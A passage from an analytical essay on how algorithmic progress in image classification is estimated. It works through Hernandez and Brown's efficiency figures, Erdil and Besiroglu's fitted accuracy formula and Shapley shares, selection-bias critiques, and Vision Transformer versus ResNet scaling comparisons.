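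Even a weak dependence on scale would change the result considerably, because a 300,000-fold increase in compute is about 18 doublings. If the gain rose by 10% with each doubling, a 25-fold gain would become about 140-fold, and effective compute would have grown 43 million-fold. If it fell by 10% with each doubling, the gain would become about 4-fold, and effective compute would have grown about 1.1 million-fold. A change this gradual would be hard to detect in Hernandez and Brown's measurements, because the two EfficientNet budgets differ by only 32-fold, or five doublings.

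They applied the factor across tasks as well as across scales. The systems at the top of the compute trend in 2018 mostly played games or processed language, and none of them was an image classifier like ShuffleNet. Hernandez and Brown recognise this and answer it with their measurements from other fields:

| Task | Old and new system | Gain | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Seq2Seq to Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
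| Translation | GNMT to Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (video game) | OpenAI Five to its retrained version | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

The calculation of the 61-fold gain is much like the one for AlexNet. Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014, used 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in its smaller version and matched Seq2Seq's score about 20% of the way through training. Dividing 4.0 × 10¹⁹ by 0.2 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸ gives 61. For Go and Dota 2, Hernandez and Brown argue that further gains of 3-fold and 5-fold, respectively, over five years would overtake the pace in vision.

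The translation results support Hernandez and Brown's view that a 25-fold gain is not too high an estimate. Seq2Seq's training run was about 80 times larger than AlexNet's, and progress was faster. But the task and the networks also differed, so the faster progress can't be attributed to scale alone. The evidence from games is weaker. Hernandez and Brown warn that those rates come from single research groups over short periods and may not be comparable with the others. In addition, the original Dota 2 run needed some of its compute because the game's makers changed the game about every two weeks during the ten months of training. None of these comparisons tests the same two methods at several scales.

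### Capabilities that no earlier system had

Hernandez and Brown think 25 is too low mainly because their method measures progress only after some network has reached the target accuracy. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had, so the method gives it a gain of 1. One could measure AlexNet's own contribution by estimating how much compute the hand-designed methods of 2011 would have needed to match it.

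They illustrate the possible size of such hidden gains with DQN, a 2013 network that learned to play Atari video games. They suggest that scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo "could easily" have taken 1,000 times more compute or more. Going back far enough, the alternative to a learning algorithm is brute-force search, which checks every possibility. The compute it needs can grow exponentially with the difficulty of the problem, so the gain over it would be astronomical. They conclude that efficiency probably often improves faster before a capability first appears than afterwards, and that a first-time capability might represent a gain of 100-fold or more.

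OpenAI compares this to the "tick-tock" pattern in chip development. A new capability first takes a lot of compute to reach, and refinements then greatly reduce the amount needed. On this view, the 44-fold figure measures only the second stage.

Hernandez and Brown are surely right that their method leaves something out, but they are guessing at the amount, with no measurement to support either the 1,000-fold or the 100-fold figure. Gains from new capabilities also have the same weakness as the bottom rows of the invented table. A new capability is by definition a target that earlier systems had not reached and perhaps could not reach. If they could not, the gain is infinite and therefore useless in an estimate of effective compute. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that such comparisons sometimes give an astronomical number without much meaning. In those cases they recommend plotting performance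 against compute for the old and the new method and studying the whole curve.

The estimate of effective compute starts from AlexNet in 2012, so it excludes AlexNet's own advance over the methods of 2011. Only capabilities that first appeared between 2012 and 2018, such as those of Seq2Seq and AlphaGo, could make the 25-fold figure too low. Whether gains from such capabilities were large for the biggest runs depends on how the older methods would have performed with far more compute, and no run in the AlexNet series is large enough to show that.

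## Estimating algorithmic progress from published vision models

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated algorithmic progress from published results, without training any networks themselves. For 124 image classifiers, they recorded the top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k, the training compute, the number of training images and the year, then fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from the other three. The networks range from AlexNet to large Vision Transformers, each at the size its designers chose. The estimate therefore covers a much wider range of compute than Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure, including far larger training runs, but nobody controlled how much compute each method received.

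### An earlier estimate from similar data

Erdil and Besiroglu extended a dataset from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), which studied how far progress depends on compute. That paper plotted the error of ImageNet models against the operations in one pass through the network, both on logarithmic scales. The fitted line had a slope of −0.11, so halving the error takes roughly 500 times more compute. Compute alone explained 43% of the variation in performance.

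When they added a time trend to allow for better algorithms, it explained another 12% of the variation. The trend implied that three years of algorithmic progress were equivalent to a 10-fold increase in compute, a halving time of about 11 months. This is close to the nine months that Erdil and Besiroglu later found. But counting the operations in a single pass leaves out savings from shorter training, which make up most of the 44-fold gain.

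Thompson and colleagues were unsure how to interpret the time trend. They thought it might apply more to reaching older levels of accuracy than to setting new records, or that better algorithms might need more compute to work. If they do, the contributions of algorithms and compute can't be cleanly separated.

### What the dataset leaves out

Erdil and Besiroglu took at most three models from each paper and made two further exclusions. One was to leave out re-implementations, which are networks rebuilt and retrained after the original paper, because they found the reported accuracies unreliable. Some of Hernandez and Brown's re-implementations were much less accurate than the originals. Their MobileNet v2 reached 68.5% top-1 accuracy, against 72.0% in the original paper, and their VGG-11 reached 86.8% top-5 accuracy, against 93.0%. As with AlexNet, though, part of the VGG-11 gap may come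 from differences in scoring.

Their other reason for excluding re-implementations is that a copy may benefit from later software, such as faster routines for graphics processors. They use the same point to explain why their halving time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, since they believe their method captures such improvements and a study of re-implementations may not. This explanation is doubtful, because their main method counts operations, which faster routines do not reduce. Better software could affect only the compute estimates they based on training time and hardware.

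Excluding re-implementations limits what the data can show about scale. Each old design appears only with the training recipe and compute budget of its own time. Testing whether a new design's advantage grows with compute would also require old designs trained with large modern budgets, and those would be re-implementations.

Erdil and Besiroglu also left out networks designed by architecture search, because they expected these to scale very differently from other models. This excludes EfficientNet, the endpoint of the 44-fold series. They seem to be right about the scaling. Tan and Le's largest EfficientNet uses about 95 times as many operations per image as the smallest and is 7.2 points more accurate. If all EfficientNets train for the same number of epochs, training compute also rises about 95-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula predicts that a 2019 network would gain only 4 to 5 points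 from that increase.

Leaving out such an efficient family of networks probably makes progress look slower than it was. It also removes useful evidence, because networks whose accuracy responds unusually to compute could reveal a gain that depends on training scale.

### Accuracy as the product of two curves

The formula uses the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

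σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Predicted accuracy is the product of two such values, one for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and compute and images are multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images. C and D are effective compute and effective data on a logarithmic scale. C rises with compute, D rises with images, and both rise with the year, which represents better algorithms.

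For AlexNet, the year term and both logarithms are zero, so the compute factor is σ(0.889) = 0.709 and the data factor is σ(1.783) = 0.856. The predicted accuracy is their product, 60.7%. Erdil and Besiroglu give AlexNet's accuracy as about 63%. The formula also includes random scatter of about two percentage points for a network with 75% accuracy.

Because the two factors are multiplied, accuracy has a ceiling when the number of images is fixed. When accuracy is high, the error is roughly the sum of a compute part and a data part. Doubling compute cuts the compute part by about 10%, and doubling the number of images cuts the data part by about 4%. With compute held constant, a year of algorithmic progress cuts the compute part by about 15%.

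### From the coefficients to a halving time

The halving time is the time in which better algorithms raise C as much as a doubling of compute would. A doubling adds 0.154 × ln 2 and a year adds 0.159, so:

halving time = ln 2 × 0.154 ÷ 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years, or 8.1 months

Erdil and Besiroglu published a halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. They bootstrapped it by repeatedly resampling their set of models with replacement, fitting the formula to each sample and averaging the resulting halving times. The average is longer than 8.1 months because the distribution is skewed by fits with a year coefficient close to zero, which give very long halving times.

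The interval is wide. At one end, algorithms make training about 10 times more efficient every year, and at the other only 1.4 times.

Erdil and Besiroglu also write that algorithmic innovation expands the effective compute budget by 100.96% each year. This figure is the ratio of the year coefficient to the compute coefficient, so it is in log units and means that effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.0096, or about 2.7, each year. Read as an ordinary percentage, it would imply only a doubling each year and a halving time of 12 months. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from the institute where Erdil and Besiroglu did this work, gives the result as 0.4 orders of magnitude per year, a factor of 2.5, which matches the halving time of 8.95 months.

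### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Later networks differ from AlexNet in their algorithms, their compute and sometimes their training data. How much each change adds to accuracy depends on the order of the changes. The next table shows this with accuracies calculated from the published coefficients, all for 1.28 million training images.

| | AlexNet's compute | 10 times AlexNet's compute |
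|---|---|---|
| Algorithms of 2012 | 60.7% | 66.4% |
| Algorithms of 2016 | 71.1% | 75.1% |

The total improvement is 14.4 points. Changing the algorithms first adds 10.4 points, and the extra compute then adds 4.0. Adding the compute first gives 5.7 points, and the better algorithms then add 8.7. Neither order is the right one, so the Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all orders. This attributes about 9.5 points (66%) to algorithms and about 4.9 (34%) to compute. With data as a third factor, there are six orders to average.

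Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the shares for pairs of well-known networks. ResNeXt-101 is a ResNet that splits its convolutions into groups, BiT-L is a very large ResNet from Google, and ViT-H/14 is a large Vision Transformer.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no change |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
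| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 | 30% | 45% | 25% |

In their summary for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute about 45% of the overall improvement to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. Most of the algorithmic share comes from better use of compute. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, for instance, better use of compute accounts for 60% of the improvement and better use of data for 5%.

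The shares hardly change when they are calculated from log-odds, which give more weight to gains near 100%, instead of accuracy. The published table of shares also lists how many points each pair of models differs by, and these figures are inconsistent. It gives 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 10.4 from ResNet-50 to BiT-L, but only 24.2 from AlexNet to BiT-L. The first figure is probably about 10 points too high. The shares themselves look correct, since the 2016 calculation above gives nearly the same split.

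### Why the algorithmic share falls

Algorithms account for 65–71% of the progress in comparisons that end in 2015 and 2016, and 25–44% in those that end later. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithmic progress mattered more in the early years and compute mattered more afterwards. They suggest that compute budgets grew fast enough to offset the need for compute-saving ideas.

A simpler explanation is that the shares depend mainly on how much compute grew between the two networks, since the formula gives algorithms the same 0.159 every year. The next table shows the algorithmic share of the rise in C over three years, with the same algorithmic progress in every row.

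| Growth in compute over three years | Share of algorithms |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 82% |
| 10-fold | 57% |
| 100-fold | 40% |
| 1,000-fold | 31% |

The entire fall in the published shares could therefore occur even if the pace and value of algorithmic work stayed the same. Extra training data further reduces the algorithmic share in the comparisons with BiT-L and ViT-H/14. ViT-H/14 is the newer of the two networks, but its algorithmic share is higher than BiT-L's in every comparison. This fits the simpler explanation, because the share can rise again when a later network does not use much more compute.

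The scarcity explanation may still be historically correct, since several of the efficiency records at AlexNet's accuracy came from networks for phones, where compute is scarce. But the falling share of gains from algorithmic progress can't confirm it, because the formula assumes that algorithmic progress has a constant pace. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred a separate estimate for each year, but they had too few models from the early years, and they warn against concluding that the pace was constant. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted the same kind of formula to text models and also found a falling share. They attribute it mainly to faster growth in compute, because they saw no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

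### A gain that is scale-invariant by assumption

The formula for C adds the year and the logarithm of compute as separate terms. Since 0.159 ÷ 0.154 is about 1.03, and e^1.03 is about 2.8, it is the same as:

C = 0.889 + 0.154 × ln(compute × 2.8^(year − 2012))

The year acts only as a multiplier on compute. A network from 2016 gets the same C as a network from 2012 with 2.8⁴, or about 62, times as much compute. This factor is the same whether the 2016 network uses 10¹⁷ FLOP or 10²³. Because of how the formula is defined, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the gain from better algorithms is the same at every scale.

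The estimated halving times vary with the target accuracy only because of the data side of the formula. If the year coefficient for data (0.019) were zero, the halving time would be 8.1 months at every target. The coefficient's confidence interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089, so zero is plausible. The shorter halving times at harder targets are weak evidence that gains grow with scale.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post by one of the researchers behind the language-model estimate, illustrates the assumption with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. A scale-invariant improvement moves the whole line to the left, and a scale-dependent one changes its slope. According to the post, statistical approaches tend to assume the slope stays the same.

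To detect a changing slope, the formula would need another term that multiplies the year by the logarithm of compute. A positive coefficient would mean that newer methods gain more from extra compute than older ones do. A reader of Erdil and Besiroglu's summary asked about something similar, namely whether compute and algorithms are substitutes or complements. The reader proposed comparing three runs:

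- a 2020 method with 100 units of compute
- a 2021 method with 10 units
- a 2022 method with 1 unit

If the 2021 run were better than both of the others, compute and algorithms would be complements, meaning each helps more when combined with the other. Erdil and Besiroglu replied that their formula treats the two as substitutes and that they had not inferred this from the data. They expected some complementarity, probably noticeable only when a method is combined with an unusual amount of compute for its time. The dataset contains few such models. They considered training some themselves, but one problem was that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale. Their formula can't represent this kind of scale-dependent gain.

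Erdil and Besiroglu note that some improvements help at every scale, while others help because computers have become larger. They therefore used networks at their published sizes, where the strengths of each design should show. This is a reasonable way to measure what researchers achieved in practice, but it mixes the effect of a method with the effect of the scale that suits it.

### Separating the year from compute

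Researchers tend to use more compute each year. If every paper in a given year used the same amount, no statistical method could separate the effect of time from the effect of compute. For example, the formula for 2016 predicts 75.1% accuracy with 10 times AlexNet's compute, but a formula that attributes all the improvement to compute could be made to fit both that point and AlexNet's. Telling which formula is right would require a 2016 network trained with unusually little or unusually much compute. Erdil and Besiroglu confirmed to the same reader that their estimate depends on such variation within each year. They think there is enough variation to estimate the main effects of time and compute, but not enough to detect an interaction between them.

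A gain that grows with training scale can look like steady progress over time. Suppose a 2015 design has an advantage over older designs that doubles with every 16-fold increase in compute, and budgets grow 4-fold a year. The measured advantage then doubles every two years, even if nobody invents anything after 2015. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes this argument about language models. The compute of notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a trend that researchers attribute to time may partly reflect growing budgets. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula has a single slope for compute, so the extra gain would be split between the compute and year coefficients.

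The year coefficient also includes the effect of everything else that improved accuracy over time. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that some methods became better adapted to ImageNet without becoming better at recognising images in general, and that their estimate counts part of this adaptation as algorithmic progress.

The effect of data in the formula is even less certain. More than half of the models use the same 1.28 million images, so the coefficient for the number of images depends on the rest. Those models usually train on a larger collection first and then on ImageNet-1k, which is not the same as training on more ImageNet photographs. Erdil and Besiroglu tried to correct for the difference, but the result was no better.

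Because the data held so little information, Erdil and Besiroglu added priors, starting assumptions that pull each coefficient towards zero unless the data pull it away. Without them, about 5% of the bootstrap samples gave unrealistic coefficients for data. The paper says that the priors are tighter for the constants (0.889 and 1.783) than for the other coefficients, but it lists a spread of 1 for the constants and 0.09 for the others, which would make the priors for the constants looser. The pull on the other coefficients is mild if 0.09 is a variance, since the standard deviation is then 0.3, about twice the estimated effects of the year and compute, but it is considerable if 0.09 is the standard deviation.

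Erdil and Besiroglu also found several local optima, which are sets of coefficients that fit better than any slightly different set. These optima were far apart and almost equally good. Depending on the version of the formula, 2% to 5% of the bootstrap samples led to an optimum other than the main one. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the priors removed this problem, but the distributions of their final coefficients still have more than one peak. They drew only 100 samples, so each end of the 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme results, and the limits of 3.55 and 25.40 months are approximate.

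### When researchers choose compute to suit their algorithms

Variation within a year can separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute only if a network's training compute is unrelated to the quality of its algorithms. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) argues that this is unlikely, because AI companies decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small experiments. He is criticizing the language-model study by Ho and colleagues, which, like the vision study, assumes that algorithms improve over time and are equally good everywhere in a given year.

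The direction of the error depends on whether teams with better algorithms use more or less compute. If they use more, which could happen because strong engineering helps with both, the estimate attributes some of their algorithmic gains to compute and understates algorithmic progress. They could also use less, since a company with better algorithms may be able to lead the market with a modest budget. The estimate would then understate the effect of compute and overstate algorithmic progress.

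Whitfill estimated the size of the error by simulation. He used the actual dates and dataset sizes of the language models, with made-up differences in the quality of their algorithms, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year (in log units, so about 1.6-fold). He ran 1,000 simulations for each degree of correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality. The standard method gave 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, since they depend on how much he assumed the algorithms differ in quality.

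Experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed find that the data-related part of a language model's error falls with an exponent of about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.04 from published models. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so if the experiments are right, progress in the use of data could be overstated about ninefold.

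Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument" and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites Whitfill as suggesting a reduction of about an order of magnitude, which is more definite than his own wording. The Epoch AI newsletter describes his point as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of a paper by the newsletter's own author.

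Whitfill believes the problem affects almost all estimates based on published models, and the vision data could be biased in either direction. ShuffleNet combined very efficient methods with small compute budgets, while Google has used large budgets for strong designs such as ViT-H/14. A rough version of his comparison is possible with EfficientNet, whose accuracy rises faster with compute than the vision formula predicts. To match that rise, the compute coefficient would have to be about twice as large. If the year coefficient stayed the same, the halving time would then double to roughly 15 months. But this is one family of networks, and the result is sensitive to the accuracy ceiling the formula assumes.

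Whitfill's preferred remedy is experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves. Hernandez and Brown's retraining came closer to this, but testing whether the gain depends on scale would require training an old and a new method at several compute budgets, with each method tuned for each budget.

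## When an advantage grows or shrinks with scale: the evidence from vision

The experiments that come closest to a controlled test of scale dependence in image classification compare convolutional networks with Vision Transformers. Some vary compute and others vary the number of training images, and the two changes have different effects.

### Learning curves with different slopes

Over a wide range, a method's error often falls by the same proportion each time its training compute grows tenfold. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, found this pattern for Vision Transformers across more than two orders of magnitude of compute. With logarithmic scales on both axes, such a curve is a straight line. Suppose that an old and a new method both behave this way:

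old error = a × C^(−α)

new error = b × C^(−β)

Here C is training compute, a and b are the errors at one unit of compute, and the exponents α and β determine how steeply the errors fall. As before, f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain, so the new method's error at C ÷ f(C) equals the old method's error at C:

b × (C ÷ f)^(−β) = a × C^(−α)

Solving for f gives:

f(C) = (a ÷ b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

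Only the last factor depends on compute. If the exponents are equal, that factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. The gain grows with compute if the new method's error falls more steeply (β greater than α) and shrinks if it falls less steeply.

As an example, the next table compares a hypothetical old method with three new ones. The old method has an error of 40% at one unit of compute and α = 1/4. Each new method has a 16-fold gain at one unit of compute.

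| Compute of the old method | Error of the old method | Gain if β = 1/4 | Gain if β = 1/3 | Gain if β = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | 12.6% | 16 | 51 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | 16 | 160 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 16 | 506 | 0.5 |

For example, the method with β = 1/3 has an error of 15.87% at one unit of compute, so it needs (15.87 ÷ 4)³, or about 62, units to reach 4%. The old method needs 10,000, or 160 times as many. By the last row, the method with β = 1/5 needs twice as much compute as the old one.

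A researcher who tested all three methods at one unit of compute would measure the same 16-fold gain for each and could not tell them apart. Even a small difference in slope can matter. With an exponent 16% larger, such as 0.29 instead of 0.25, the gain would rise by about 10% with each doubling of compute. That rise would turn Hernandez and Brown's 25-fold gain into about 140-fold for the largest runs of 2018.

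With equal slopes, the gain in compute stays constant, but the gain in accuracy shrinks as compute grows. With β = 1/4, the new method's error is 20% against 40% at one unit of compute and 2% against 4% at 10,000 units. Its lead falls from 20 points to 2, although the compute-equivalent gain stays at 16. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which is about language models, calls an advance compute-independent if it improves on the older method by a similar amount at low and high compute. If the improvement is measured in points of accuracy, this test would wrongly classify a constant gain in compute as compute-dependent.

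### Christiano's test for adaptation to bigger computers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the same problem for chess programs in 2021 in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Programmers write chess programs for the computers of their day, so a modern program may outperform an older one partly because it suits a modern computer. Christiano splits progress into three factors: bigger computers, better software, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Public data makes it fairly easy to separate the first two, but not the third.

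He proposed two matches between an old and a new program:

- Run the old program on the hardware of its own time, and find how little compute the new program needs to beat it.
- Run the new program on modern hardware, and find how much compute the old program needs to compete with it.

He imagined that the new program might need only 1% of the old hardware in the first match, and that the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware in the second. The first match measures the absolute improvement at the level programmers optimised the old program for, while the second also includes the adaptation to bigger computers. Most published rates of progress would fall between the two.

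The two matches can give very different gains for the invented method with β = 1/3. Suppose the old method's native budget is 1 unit and the new method's is 10,000. In the first match, the gain is 16-fold. In the second, the new method reaches an error of 0.74%, which the old method would need 8.7 million units to match, so the gain is 870-fold. The second gain is 54 times the first, and adaptation accounts for that factor. If the slopes were equal, both matches would give a 16-fold gain.

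The 44-fold reduction comes from the first match, with AlexNet as the old program. Christiano wanted to use whichever modern program works best on very small computers, and networks designed for phones come close to this. The second match would require enlarging AlexNet until it equalled a modern network trained on a modern budget, which Hernandez and Brown did not try.

Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for the chess experiment. One commenter had already run modern programs on much less compute, but the other half of the experiment, running old programs on new hardware, had still not been done. The same commenter reported that a neural-network program gained slightly more from extra compute than conventional programs did and lost more when compute was scarce, which is the pattern adaptation would produce.

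Researchers may also have found methods that suit large runs because they were working on large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests this as one explanation for evidence that progress in AI has favoured large scales. It adds that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might instead develop methods that make ever better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. MobileNet and ShuffleNet are examples from vision, since their designers had to work within the limits of a phone. If this explanation is right, the measured dependence on scale partly reflects what people chose to work on.

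### A transformer at the budget of 1989

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran an informal version of the first match with a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 grey images of 16 × 16 pixels. The original training took three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop. At 64,000 multiply-adds per image and 23 epochs, training takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, roughly eight million times less than AlexNet's.

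The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used similar ones from a later collection. His copy of the network misread 4.1% of the test digits, against 5.0% for the original. He then replaced the loss function, optimiser and activation function with modern versions, and added dropout and small random shifts of the training images. The error fell to 1.6%. Training took almost four times as long, but training with the old recipe for longer had not helped much.

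He also built a tiny Vision Transformer with about the same number of weights and operations as the 1989 network, but could not get it to match the convolutional network. He thought other modern ideas, such as residual connections and batch normalisation, only start to matter in much larger networks.

Both observations suggest that some methods help more as scale grows, and that at very small budgets they give no gain or make results worse. The evidence is thin, though. Karpathy gives no error rate for the tiny transformer, which he tried as one of several quick experiments. The training set was also very small, so the transformer may have been limited by too few images rather than too little compute.

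The changes to the training recipe, by contrast, gave about the same relative improvement with about seven times as much data. With 7,291 training images, they reduced the number of misread digits by 61%, from 82 to 32. With 50,000 images, they reduced it by 56%, from 54 to 24.

### More training images

A convolutional network has some assumptions about images built into its design, which researchers call inductive bias. Each filter covers only neighbouring pixels and is applied the same way everywhere in the image. A Vision Transformer compares all patches with each other from the first layer, so it has to learn from examples that nearby patches are usually related.

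In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested how many examples this takes. They trained Vision Transformers (ViTs) on three datasets: ImageNet-1k with 1.3 million images, ImageNet-21k with 14 million, and JFT-300M, a private Google collection, with 303 million. They then fine-tuned each network, continuing the training briefly on ImageNet-1k at a higher resolution, and measured its top-1 accuracy. In the model names, B stands for "Base", L for "Large", and the number is the patch width in pixels.

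| Network | Trained on ImageNet-1k | Trained on ImageNet-21k | Trained on JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 73.4% | 81.3% | 80.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 76.5% | 85.2% | 87.1% |

When trained on ImageNet-1k, large ResNets beat the transformers, and the larger transformer was less accurate than the smaller one with the same patch size. When trained on the two larger datasets, the transformers overtook the ResNets. Their gain seems to grow with scale, but the compute grew along with the data. Training for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k processes about 0.4 billion images, while seven epochs on JFT-300M process 2.1 billion. ViT-L/16 trained for 14 epochs on JFT-300M, or 4.2 billion images, which took 11 times as much compute as 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k.

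A second experiment isolates the effect of data better. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on random subsets of JFT with 9, 30 and 90 million images, and on the full set, and compared pairs of networks that need about the same compute per image. ViT-B/32 was much less accurate than ResNet-50 with 9 million images and more accurate with 90 million or more. The same reversal occurred between ViT-L/16 and a double-width ResNet-152. Because compute per image was similar within each pair, the number of images must explain most of the reversal. The transformers overfitted more on the small subsets, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues deliberately added no extra regularization to prevent this, so a better training recipe would probably have changed the number of images at which the transformers overtook the ResNets.

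At much smaller scales, the ResNet's advantage grows with data instead. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) trained ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 from random weights on 100 to 40,000 images and measured epistemic error, the part of the error that better learning could remove. With 100 images, the transformer had slightly lower epistemic error, at 0.131 against 0.160 for the ResNet. With 40,000, the ResNet's had fallen sixfold to 0.026, while the transformer's had fallen only to 0.117. ViT-B/16 uses roughly ten times as many operations per image as ResNet-18, so the models were not compared at equal compute.

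Together, the two studies suggest that the ResNet's lead over the transformer first grows with more data, then shrinks and reverses. Comparing the networks at only two amounts of data could therefore miss this pattern. But the studies' results can't be joined into a single curve, because the images, networks and measures of error all differ.

### More compute with the data held fixed

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also ran a study in which only the network and the compute changed. They trained seven ResNets, six Vision Transformers and five hybrids on JFT-300M for 7 or 14 epochs, all with the same optimiser. The dataset was large enough not to limit any of the networks. They concluded that the transformers needed 2 to 4 times less compute than the ResNets to reach the same accuracy, averaged over five test datasets.

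Their published accuracies and compute totals are enough to calculate the gain at several compute budgets. For each ImageNet accuracy in the table, the compute a ResNet would need is estimated by interpolating between the two nearest ResNets, with compute on a logarithmic scale. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Vision Transformer | Top-1 accuracy | Compute (exaFLOP) | Compute a ResNet needs (exaFLOP) | Gain |
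|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 80.7% | 55 | 98 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 84.4% | 196 | 450 | 2.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 224 | 420 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/16, 7 epochs | 86.3% | 783 | 1,820 | 2.3 |
| ViT-L/16, 14 epochs | 87.1% | 1,567 | 3,100 | 2.0 |

The gain stays close to 2 while the transformer's compute grows 28-fold. Over the range of accuracies in the table, the error falls with an exponent of about 0.12 for both kinds of network, so the slopes in the formula are nearly equal. This is the clearest case in vision of a gain that does not depend on compute. There are too few networks to rule out a modest trend, but enough to rule out a strong one. Even the smallest of these runs used about 100 times as much compute as AlexNet's.

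In Christiano's test, let ResNets be the old method and Vision Transformers the new one. ResNets win the first comparison, because the transformers of 2020 did worse on ImageNet-1k, the dataset for which He and colleagues designed ResNets. In the second comparison, with 303 million images, the ResNet needs about twice the transformer's compute. The transformer's advantage is therefore an adaptation, and the subset experiment suggests that it is mainly an adaptation to more data.

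Comparisons of published models can be misleading. In the same paper, ViT-L/16 reached 87.8% after 680 TPU core-days, while the ResNet BiT-L reached 87.5% after 9,900. This is a 15-fold difference, compared with about 2-fold in the controlled study. Dosovitskiy and colleagues caution that the training schedule, the optimiser and other settings also affect such figures.

The pattern is different for hybrids, which first process the image with a small ResNet and then pass the result to a transformer. The next table gives their gain over a plain Vision Transformer, calculated in the same way.

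| Hybrid (ResNet-50 plus) | Top-1 accuracy | Compute (exaFLOP) | Compute a plain ViT needs (exaFLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 84.9% | 106 | 290 | 2.7 |
| ViT-L/32 | 85.7% | 246 | 500 | 2.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.6% | 274 | 470 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/16, 7 epochs | 86.6% | 859 | 1,010 | 1.2 |
| ViT-L/16, 14 epochs | 87.1% | 1,668 | 1,567 | 0.9 |

The hybrid's gain shrinks steadily and is gone at about 1,600 exaFLOP. This somewhat surprised Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who expected the convolutional layers to help at any size. Perhaps a large transformer learns the local patterns by itself. If they had tested only the smallest hybrid, they might have concluded that it gave a 2.7-fold gain for runs of any size.

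A more recent comparison also suggests that the gain shrinks with scale. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a standard ViT with uViT, which merges two kinds of layer that normally alternate in a transformer. With identical training, uViT was clearly better at the Small size, but the gap narrowed at the larger Base size. This is weaker evidence than the hybrids provide, because it covers only two sizes and measures a gap in performance, which can narrow even when the gain in compute stays constant.

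### Image augmentation as a substitute for data

Longer training on ImageNet-1k eventually leads to overfitting, so an experiment that increases compute but not the number of images tests both how well a method uses compute and how well it works with too few images.

Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, separated the effects of dataset size and compute. They trained Vision Transformers for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k and for 30 epochs on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger, so both runs used roughly the same compute. A third run used ImageNet-21k for 300 epochs, with ten times the compute. For each network they tried 28 combinations of image augmentation, dropout, stochastic depth and weight decay. The table lists top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k after fine-tuning. Ti ("Tiny") and S ("Small") are the smaller networks.

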